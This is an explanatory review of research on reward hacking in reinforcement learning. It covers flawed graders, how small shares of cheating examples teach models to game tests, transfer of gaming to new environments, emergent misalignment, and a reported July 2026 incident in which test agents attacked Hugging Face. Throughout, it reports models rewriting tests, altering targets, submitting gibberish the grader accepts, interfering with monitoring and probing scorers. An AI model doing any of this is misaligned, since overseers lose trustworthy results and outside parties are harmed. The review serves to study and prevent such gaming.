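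Collapse is probably harder to reverse because an accurate grader can only reward right answers that the model still produces. If 0.6% of attempts are right, a group of four contains a right answer about 2% of the time. In the other groups, every attempt gets the same failing grade, so those groups produce no update. The accurate grader therefore has to be introduced while the model still gets a reasonable number of answers right.

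*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a more targeted remedy, in which an auditor checks individual answers that the grader has accepted. It also proves that some outside check is necessary. If a grader accepts the same answers in two cases, but all of them are right in one case and some are wrong in the other, the rewards, updates and training logs are identical, so no alarm based on them alone can tell the cases apart. A person who reads the transcripts can still detect cheating, but only by using knowledge about correctness that the grader didn't supply.

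In their experiment, a small Qwen model replaced digits in a sequence according to rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong, so copying the hint earned a reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a set of examples in which 30% were correct and 30% copied the hint, so the model didn't have to discover copying by itself. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

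The remedy adds a correction to each update that lowers the probability of accepted answers that an audit found to be wrong. The researchers adjusted the correction so that it shouldn't reduce the overall acceptance rate. Probability then moves from wrong accepted answers to right ones. When the auditor checked each accepted answer with 25% probability, the model finished with 95.2% of its answers right, compared with 97.2% when the auditor checked all of them.

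We can't rank these remedies because the experiments used different tasks and models, though checking a quarter of the accepted answers seems like less work than using an accurate grader on half of all steps. Moya and colleagues also had perfect audits of short answers. Mechanize estimates that each task is used for 320 rollouts over its lifetime. If half of those passed, checking a quarter of the passing ones would take 40 audits per task, and auditing a long coding attempt is much harder than checking a few digits.

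### Flaws in real graders

When researchers plant errors in a grader, they can easily see cause and effect, but these errors may be easier for models to exploit than the flaws of real graders. Experiments without planted errors suggest that models also exploit a grader's accidental flaws if they find them.

For instance, in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find logical rules. The model was given descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and had to give a rule that explained the labels, such as "eastbound trains have a red car". The grader checked only whether the response reproduced the labels, so the model could pass by listing the eastbound trains. A stricter grader renamed the trains before checking the response, so that a list of names would fail but a real rule would still work.

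Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each grader. Under the weak grader, a gap opened between the reward the model earned and the reward the stricter grader would have given. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gap appeared around step 250, halfway through training. Under the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero. The flaw was deterministic, so using a program instead of a language model as the grader doesn't guarantee safety.

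Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a more accurate grader of mathematics answers can be worse to train with. They graded a Qwen model's answers with fixed rules and had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Training with this combined grader gave an average benchmark score of 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better. It accepted 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its acceptances were more often correct.

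But after about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned grader, the reward rose sharply while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The run's best score was 55.6, almost the same as with the rules alone.

The original small grader was also easy to fool when the researchers attacked it directly. They suspect the model in training was too weak to find the grader's flaws, in which case a stronger model might find them. A different grader, which gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, resisted both the direct attacks and the training run. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of grader when rules aren't enough.

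Whether a model finds a flaw also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against one language model judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in random seed. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A single short run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

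### Leaky tests that models did not exploit

Some real grader flaws seem to do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, which accept many wrong programs. Another five used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The runs were otherwise the same, and each lasted 400 steps.

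The models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower than the others on new tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Some of the extra reward was legitimate. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. In many other cases, an extra test was faulty or used an invalid input.

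The false passes also didn't become more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Their share didn't grow in two other small models either, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. This is surprising at first, because in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was wrong.

A likely explanation is that the wrong programs shared no trick. They were real attempts at the tasks, with bugs that the tests missed, and the untrained models already made many of the same mistakes. A bug that passes on one task is unlikely to pass on another, so training had no general habit like writing "python" to reinforce. Correct programs also passed, whereas a wrong answer key penalises correct attempts.

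The result supports using imperfect tests only under the conditions studied, which were short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model might find a general way to defeat weak tests, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, which tasks would reward incorrect programs. Before training, the model made 16 attempts at each task, and Zhang looked for programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks with such programs, 45.9% of rewarded attempts during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the false positives.

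A lab could use the same attempts to look for common phrases with a negative conditional advantage. This search would still miss tricks that the untrained model rarely or never tries, and the gibberish in Huang and colleagues' experiment became a problem only after about 450 training steps.

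## How small a share of gameable data teaches a model to game its grader

Fine-tuning can accidentally teach a model to cheat, and reinforcement learning can amplify the habit even if it is rare. Developers often begin by training a model to imitate a stronger model's successful rollouts, some of which may have succeeded by cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a few such examples.

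### A number puzzle with an editable test

In the game Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to combine several numbers into a target, using each number once. Khalifa and colleagues gave models the puzzle as two program files. One contained the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other the test. The model returned edited versions of both files, and the grader ran the returned test. A model could therefore pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it could reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

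The proxy reward was 1 if the returned test passed. The true reward was 1 if the solution worked for the original puzzle, which a program can check exactly. The researchers kept the true reward out of the main training runs and used it only to count cheating.

The fine-tuning data came from about 16,000 rollouts by OpenAI's o4-mini, filtered to the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and a filter based on the proxy reward can't remove a cheat that passes. The models trained on this data for five epochs, then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, with eight rollouts per puzzle.

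### Which models learned to cheat

Khalifa and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, two of them learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have tampered with every test.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning with 1.2% cheating, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
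| Qwen2.5-3B | Cheated on about 60% of puzzles | Not stated |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Cheated, rate not stated | Not stated |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Did not learn to cheat | Peaked at 80–90% |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to cheat | Peaked at 80–90%, after a slower start |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to cheat | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to cheat | Below 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not learn to cheat | No sustained cheating, rate not stated |
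| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to cheat | Near zero |

Right after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated, so a test at that point would have found little wrong. The cheating grew during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 85% of puzzles with ordinary random sampling and on 96% when it always chose the most probable next word. True reward fell for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B as the cheating spread.

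Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so Khalifa and colleagues also removed every cheating rollout from the data and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, its best result in any condition they tried. For this model, the cheating therefore depended on the roughly 190 cheating examples. They did not run this control on the other models.

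It isn't clear why some models resisted. Larger models seem more susceptible, but Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. Training also updated all the weights of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters but only a small set of added weights in the larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of the training method.

The examples may also have taught Qwen2.5-7B a particular way of cheating. It almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

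Removing the cheats before fine-tuning requires checking each example accurately, but only once. Khalifa and colleagues also tried cutting the reward for a cheat from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75 during reinforcement learning, and cheating stayed below 20% while true reward continued to improve. In this environment, a program can detect cheating by comparing the returned files with the originals, but most environments have no such simple detector. Telling the model not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but with the stricter of two such instructions, true reward fell to zero.

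### Larger doses in a smaller dataset

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The table gives approximate cheating rates after reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% and 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

All three models started cheating later with the 5% dose than with the larger ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, that was the only lasting difference.

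Khalifa and colleagues attribute these differences to the share of cheats, because the size of the dataset stayed fixed. But the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400, so the test can't separate the effects of share and number. The two experiments together weakly suggest that share mattered more. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on less than 20% of puzzles after seeing about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, and on about 80% after seeing only 100 among 2,000. In Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, by contrast, a fixed number was enough regardless of the dataset's size. But the larger dataset also gave Llama-3.2-3B almost eight times as many examples, so the model may have cheated less because it was better at the puzzles.

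The results for Qwen2.5-3B point the same way. The model cheated about 60% of the time without fine-tuning, but 19% of the time after fine-tuning on data with 5% cheats. The 1,900 honest examples may have helped it earn rewards without cheating. The test had no group fine-tuned on data with 0% cheats, which would have shown how much honest examples help on their own.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested smaller shares of a different kind of cheating. Their graders were language models that accept certain worthless answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They took 2,000 correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, replaced some with 14 kinds of worthless answer, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data.

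The main comparison covered 112 combinations of run and answer type at each dose. Exploitation took off in none of them at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, a trend just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The 14 answer types also competed with each other and together replaced about a quarter of the data. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues used only two types, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and the model learned to exploit one of them in every run.

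The same dose can have different effects because the grader must also accept the trick. Lyu and colleagues calculate a trick's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded cheats per training step, by multiplying how often the model tries the trick by how often the grader accepts it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a trick, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. No trick with an initial exposure below 1.9 per step, out of 256 rollouts, took off within 300 steps in those runs. Without the added examples, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the grader had accepted every trick, and the control runs showed no exploitation.

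### When only some reinforcement learning tasks are gameable

All these experiments measure gameable data as a share of the examples that a model imitates. During reinforcement learning, every Countdown-Code task had an editable test, but in the cheap environments a lab buys, perhaps 2% of the tasks are gameable. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of gameable reinforcement learning tasks while training a language model.

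The closest experiment is in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), which used a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. *Wrong the Same Way* varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, which changed how many problems one trick worked on while keeping the number of grader errors the same.

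Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, but when all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. The effect of sharing a wrong answer was much stronger with GRPO in groups of eight. In that setup, the shared wrong answer became more common than before training once about 27% of the problems accepted it. With another training method, this threshold was about 7%.

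This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others too, while problems that reject it make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an answer no longer mattered.

In a simplified version of the theory, training makes a trick more common if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the model's attempts in general. This comparison gives more weight to problems on which the model often tries the trick. A model that tries the trick everywhere therefore gets many rejections, which teach it to use the trick less, while a model that uses the trick only where it works gets hardly any.

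The 27% and 7% thresholds probably don't carry over to language models. Even in this small network, at the two highest learning rates in one setup, training amplified wrong answers that the grader accepted on only one problem.

### What a 2% share contributes to training

Suppose that 2% of tasks always pay for cheating, that the model always cheats on them, and that it succeeds honestly on 5% of attempts at the rest. Cheating then supplies this share of all reward:

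0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.29

About 29% of the reward comes from the 2% of tasks that can be gamed, because cheating succeeds 20 times as often as honest work. Cheating would account for 67% of the reward if honest work succeeded 1% of the time, and about 4% if it succeeded 50% of the time.

Moya and colleagues show why this share matters when training simply maximises average reward. Cheats then influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so their influence grows as cheating spreads. But cheating needn't keep spreading, because updates that favour right answers over rejected ones may also make cheats less common relative to right answers, and this effect can outweigh the cheats' influence.

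Group normalization compares each attempt's reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same task. If the model cheats on every attempt at the gameable tasks, as assumed above, those attempts all earn the same reward, so cheating supplies 29% of the reward but has no effect on the update. It affects the update earlier in training, when the model cheats on only some attempts.

Suppose the model cheats on half of its attempts at the gameable tasks and the other half fail. If k of the G attempts in a group pass, the advantages of those k attempts add up to √(k(G − k)). Averaging this sum over groups of eight gives the share of all positive advantage in training that goes to cheating.

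| Honest success on the other 98% of tasks | Cheating's share of reward | Cheating's share of positive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 27% |
| 5% | 17% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 95% | 1% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 27% |

Normalization reduces the influence of cheating when honest success is rare, because a lone honest success gets a very large advantage. It increases that influence when honest success is nearly certain, because most sound tasks then produce groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. A lab that keeps training on tasks its model has mastered therefore lets a few gameable tasks dominate the update. Discarding the groups with identical rewards, as *DAPO* does, wouldn't change cheating's share of the update.

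This shows how strongly training rewards cheating where it works, but not whether the model will start cheating on sound tasks. Suppose instead that the model tries a trick rarely, and equally often on every task. On a gameable task, if the trick is the only one of eight attempts to pass, it gets an advantage of +2.65. On a sound task it fails, and if the other seven attempts each have a 5% chance of passing, its average advantage is about −0.12. Weighted by each kind's share of tasks, the push towards the trick is 0.02 × 2.65 = 0.05 and the push against it is 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.12, so the trick should become less common.

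If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the weight against the trick falls to about 0.03, and the trick should spread. The weights for and against the trick balance when honest attempts succeed about 2% of the time, the same as the share of gameable tasks, which agrees with Li and colleagues' simplified rule. A small share of gameable tasks is therefore most dangerous when the sound tasks are very hard for the model, or when the model can tell which tasks are gameable.

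### How difficulty affects the onset of cheating

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports small experiments on difficulty. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts that had to meet requirements such as exactly five sentences and no commas. Without telling the model, the researchers added a reward for including the word "silver". They varied how the requirements counted toward the score.

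| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until half of responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements had to be met | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counted | 100% from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement was enough | 100% from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 67% to 95% | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 72% to 90% | 77 |

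The model learned the trick soonest when the task was nearly impossible or already mastered, and most slowly when the model could still improve gradually. As in the calculation above, the trick had the most influence when the intended task produced few differences between attempts. Prime Intellect also found that a requirement meant to block the trick could make the model learn it sooner. When the letter "v" was banned, the model lost part of its task score for using "silver", but the ban also made the task harder, and the model adopted the word anyway. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

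Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems. They ran 12 pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems and the other on easy ones. The untrained model solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. In seven pairs, the model learned to exploit the grader on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. An accepted cheat received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, because fewer of the other attempts in its group passed.

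The two experiments had different results on easy tasks, probably because the tricks differ. A model can add the word "silver" to a perfect response and earn extra reward. A lone "{" replaces the answer, so it gains little if the model would have answered correctly anyway. Most cheating on coding tasks also replaces a real answer, which suggests that hard tasks are the greater risk.

Models also try to cheat more often on harder tasks, even without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, along with files containing a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. Cheating increased with difficulty in most combinations of model and puzzle, though each combination had only ten games per level. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that some models that never cheated on standard tasks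 did so on harder versions. A lab that buys harder tasks to keep up with a stronger model may therefore get more attempts at cheating and a larger advantage for each successful one.

### Predicting when cheating takes over

A trick's initial frequency also affects how soon it becomes common. Prime Intellect asked the Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" began at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" began at 0.16% and had reached 48% when the run ended at step 100.

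Prime Intellect concludes that training can find any trick the model ever produces, and that rare ones only take longer. The experiment can't establish this for tricks much rarer than those it tested. The lowest starting rates are rough estimates, consistent with just one or two occurrences in 640 stories. With a batch of 128, "Tuesday" initially earned about 0.2 rewards per step, well below the 1.9 that a trick needed in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, so a threshold from one setup may not apply to another.

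In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the onset of cheating in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of all rollouts cheated. In most runs, the model could pass by writing its own test function, and in the rest by memorising the example outputs. A model with a higher initial rate of cheating sometimes took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different steps.

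Two common training choices made the model start gaming the grader earlier. One was using more rollouts per problem, which gives the model more chances to find a way to cheat. The other was putting the easiest problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where the model has few honest successes to learn from instead of cheating.

They also built a simulator that tracks how often the model solves each problem honestly, cheats or fails, and how success on one problem changes behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model. The simulator's predictions of the median onset were off by 11% on average, while estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 24%.

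The researchers also used the simulator to help choose problem orders that delayed onset. In real training, the model took almost twice as long on average to reach onset with the four orders they designed and chose this way as with four baseline orders, and it solved slightly more problems honestly before then. This suggests that a lab can delay cheating without repairing any tasks. But every problem in these runs was gameable, and the researchers already had a detector for the cheating.

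The simulator also estimates how much cheating on one problem encourages cheating on others. The problems it ranked highest included one where the model had memorised the example outputs. At first, such memorising was rare and ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were common, but memorising eventually dominated training. An audit that starts with the problems that have the most false passes could therefore miss those that spread cheating the most.

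## Whether gaming learned in some environments carries over to others

Most of the experiments so far measured cheating in the environment where the model had learned it. A lab that trains on thousands of environments also needs to know whether its model will try to game graders it has never seen. A gameable task mainly spoils the model's work on similar tasks unless the gaming carries over to new graders, in which case a few such tasks can change how the model behaves on sound tasks and after release. Khalifa and colleagues saw cheating carry over from Countdown-Code to ordinary programming problems, but their models had learned it in a single environment.

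### Training on many kinds of flaw

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes a broader test than earlier experiments, which had mostly offered one to three exploits that worked every time and that a model could memorise without looking at the task. Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments that could be gamed. Some were existing environments that were already gameable or that the researchers edited to be. They wrote others from scratch, including one whose tasks tested programs in different ways so that no single trick would work on all of them.

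Nobody told the models about the flaws. Yudelson and Ivanov ordered the tasks to encourage exploration and changed the mix as the models mastered some environments. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily and then learned many kinds, such as tampering with tests, copying expected answers and interfering with the software that runs the tests. GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat before doing so, but Kimi never did, even when its exploit took several steps.

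Both models also found a trick that worked on every task in the environment designed to rule out such tricks. It didn't become their usual method, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training. This weakens the case for relying on variety to protect against gaming, which assumes that a trick that works on one grader will fail on the next. Graders that look different may still rely on the same software, and training across many of them rewards a model for finding what they share.

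### What carried over and what did not

The researchers then tested the models in environments kept out of training. These included ImpossibleBench, which measures how readily a model exploits test cases; School of Reward Hacks, which covers many tasks unrelated to programming; and a chess match against a strong engine. The trained models tried to cheat much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often.

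Another new environment tested whether a model would speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. Gaming there rose steadily as training continued in the other environments. The model mostly used a method the researchers hadn't expected: it did the slow calculations in advance and reused the results while the timer was running. But the exploits it had learned in training included doing work before a timer starts, so it seems more likely to have reused that exploit than to have invented a new one.

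Transfer failed in some environments where Yudelson and Ivanov had expected it to be easy, including one that closely resembled the training tasks. In a maze task, the model could have found and read the file that calculated its reward. It rarely looked, but when it did, it gamed the reward successfully. In a number-guessing task, both models took the highest-reward action once they found it, but they seldom explored enough to find it. In the transcripts, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, sometimes after misunderstanding what the grader would reward.

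Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of transferable tricks, with a slight preference for using them over honest work. The gains were large on tasks that were close to the training set or had an obvious scoring method, and small elsewhere. A general drive to maximise reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a reward could be gamed.

They also consider less interesting explanations. One is that they trained too little or with poor settings. Kimi was hard to train, GPT-OSS began producing random text late in its run (they discarded that part), and a small penalty for long responses may have discouraged both models from exploring. Another is that nearly all the training environments involved software engineering, so the tricks suited that kind of work. The models did game coding tasks much more than others, but they also gamed the non-programming parts of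 School of Reward Hacks more than before, so what they learned wasn't confined to code.

The experiment has no control group trained on similar tasks with sound graders, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general. Other researchers compared DeepSeek-V3 with the related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tasks and found far more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which had gone through more reinforcement learning. Neither experiment shows how much of the extra gaming came from flawed tasks.

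### Tricks or a drive to please the grader

A month later, researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published evidence that GPT-OSS had learned more than a set of tricks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, built on GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Both are probably Yudelson and Ivanov's models.

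Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and measures whether its behaviour follows. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented articles and papers in which graders reward one programming style, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers calculate

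grader gap = share using the style when the grader favours it − share using it when the grader opposes it

The contrast matters because a model might adopt a style simply because it appears often in the documents, or because the model infers that users want it too. Here the documents for both copies describe both styles, and each copy has to follow either the grader's preference or the other authority's. If a model used a style in 93% of programs when the grader favoured it and 7% when the grader opposed it, the gap would be 86 percentage points.

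That was the average gap for the GPT-OSS reward hacker on one style, compared with 33 for the original GPT-OSS. The Kimi reward hacker changed much less, which fits its less successful training.

The two sets of results are compatible if a model's tendency to satisfy a grader is separate from its tendency to search for ways to do so. In Højmark and colleagues' test, the documents supplied the grader's preference, and following it took no effort. In the maze, the model had to find out how its reward worked. GPT-OSS may therefore have acquired a strong tendency to do whatever the grader appears to reward, but little persistence in finding out what that is. This would also explain why it gamed new tasks mainly when their scoring was obvious.

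The larger gap may not extend to other work, because choosing a programming style is close to what the models did in training. The gap grew during an OpenAI training run meant to make its o3 model more capable. Reinforcement learning may therefore increase it even when nobody sets out to teach cheating, although Højmark and colleagues don't say how many of that run's tasks were gameable.

### Earlier evidence and differences between models

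Researchers had already seen some transfer in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. They gave it four sets of simple tasks whose graders favoured undesirable answers, such as ones that agreed with the user's opinion. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every prompt and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. It then gamed four new sets of tasks 2.6 times as often on average. The increase was 19 percentage points when the model had to choose between a good program and a bad one that passed a faulty test, but only 1 point when it could hide an email reporting its own mistakes.

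In its written reasoning, the model also considered more often how someone would evaluate its answer. The researchers suggested that such reasoning earns reward in every gameable environment, so training strengthens it more than any trick that works in only one. However, their tasks were very easy to game, and every task in this part of the training was gameable. In a related experiment, even fine-tuning on honest answers usually increased gaming, so a comparison with an untrained model can mislead.

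In a later experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating required serious harm. All the tasks had a similar structure and included a description of how the grader would calculate the reward, so the model again had little need to search for a way to cheat.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, separates the ability to find new exploits from the inclination to look for them. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds, and then tested them on the other 13.

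| Instruction at test time | GPT-OSS 20b | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Look for exploits | About 35% | About 35% |
| No mention of exploits | About 25% | Under 5% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally good at finding unseen exploits when asked, but without being asked, GPT-OSS kept using them while Qwen mostly stopped. EleutherAI had earlier tried to teach smaller Qwen3 models to cheat through reinforcement learning, but they learned very slowly unless prompted to look for flaws. Many of the apparent exploits in one of those runs were honest but buggy solutions that passed because the tests were weak.

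Yet Qwen models can readily learn to cheat when the same trick keeps working. In Countdown-Code, Qwen3-8B cheated on most puzzles after fine-tuning on data that included a small share of cheating examples. A model may therefore repeat a trick it knows without becoming more inclined to look for others. Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used Qwen models. If Qwen carries gaming over to new flaws less than other families do, those studies could make flawed environments look safer than they are. However, EleutherAI compared only a few models, and the table shows the effect of imitation, not reinforcement learning.

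### Whether gaming leads to broader misalignment

Some earlier experiments found that models that had learned to cheat or write insecure code also behaved deceptively or maliciously in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov looked for this and found almost none. Misaligned answers to general questions about a model's views and wishes stayed at around 1%. Behavioural tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and similar conduct gave scores near zero. Kimi did sometimes interfere with a monitoring system, but it had also done so before training.

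They then tried to provoke misalignment by adding, partway through training, an emphatic instruction never to reward hack. A model that kept hacking would then be learning to defy its developers. Gaming fell briefly and then recovered. The models' reasoning never mentioned the instruction, and their scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

The choice of models probably isn't the whole explanation, because both became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples instead. Earlier experiments may have produced more misalignment because they first told the models about the exploits, through documents or prompts. This might lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single bad trait and see itself as having it, while a model that discovers exploits one at a time may treat them only as ways to pass tests.

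In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open-weight models on programming problems with three exploits. They told the models about the exploits and still got inconsistent results. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In others, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the exploits.

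Most models learned to cheat, but their average misalignment scores were usually low and depended heavily on one or two tests. The most misaligned model that had learned from documents alone averaged 12.8%. It framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test, but its rate was no higher than 5.5% on the other three that Golechha and colleagues list. When the prompt described the exploits, GPT-OSS 120b was little more misaligned than a version trained without exploits, which is close to Yudelson and Ivanov's result. Training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misalignment scores of two models, including GPT-OSS 120b. Some misalignment in such experiments may therefore come from the documents rather than the cheating.

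Low scores on these tests are reassuring only for situations like the tests. Yudelson and Ivanov saw essentially no bad behaviour where there was no clear or guessable reward, and a commenter on their post asked whether misalignment would appear with prompts more like those in training. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus suggests that it could, since that model behaved normally in most settings but cheated in those it took to be graded. Another commenter knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to cause broad misalignment by teaching reward hacking, so published results may overstate how often this happens.

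### Why variety can spread gaming as well as skill

If training in many environments teaches a model skills that work in new ones, it may also teach gaming that carries over. A model can memorise a single flaw, but training on many kinds of flaw teaches it more tricks and gives it more practice at choosing between them.

A simple calculation shows how the number of tricks can grow even if the average quality of the environments stays the same. Suppose there are 20 kinds of exploit, and each occurs independently in 0.5% of a vendor's environments. The expected number of kinds in a collection of n environments is

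20 × (1 − 0.995^n)

A collection of 50 environments contains about 4 of the 20 kinds on average, while a collection of 1,000 contains nearly all of them. In both collections, about 10% of the environments are gameable.

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from varied exploits. Golechha and colleagues expect a model to memorise the exploits if there are few and to learn a general habit of seeking reward if there are many, because that is the simplest solution in each case. They think this habit would make broader misalignment more likely. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied exploits and saw less misalignment. They suggest that variety might teach a model separate tricks without giving it a sense of itself as a cheater, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The two projects also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't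 settle the question.

Researchers could test this by training models on the same number of gameable tasks with 1, 5 or 20 kinds of exploit, then evaluating them on kinds they hadn't seen. EleutherAI's collection would allow a small version of this experiment. EleutherAI also wants to test whether removing only the easy exploits prevents a model from learning to cheat. This matters because audits are more likely to catch obvious flaws.

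Yudelson and Ivanov also did not mix in a large majority of sound environments, which a lab would do. Sound environments discourage a model from trying tricks everywhere, but not from first checking whether a grader is flawed, and more variety would give it more practice at telling flawed graders from sound ones. There is some sign of such checking in a frontier model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its Fable 5 model increasingly kept track during training of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this sometimes affected its behaviour.

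Yudelson and Ivanov designed their environments to teach cheating, and kept them private in case they ended up in a real model's training data. They thought labs might train on large numbers of public environments without filtering them properly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows what gaming can look like when a model searches persistently. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, traced much of the activity to agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible.

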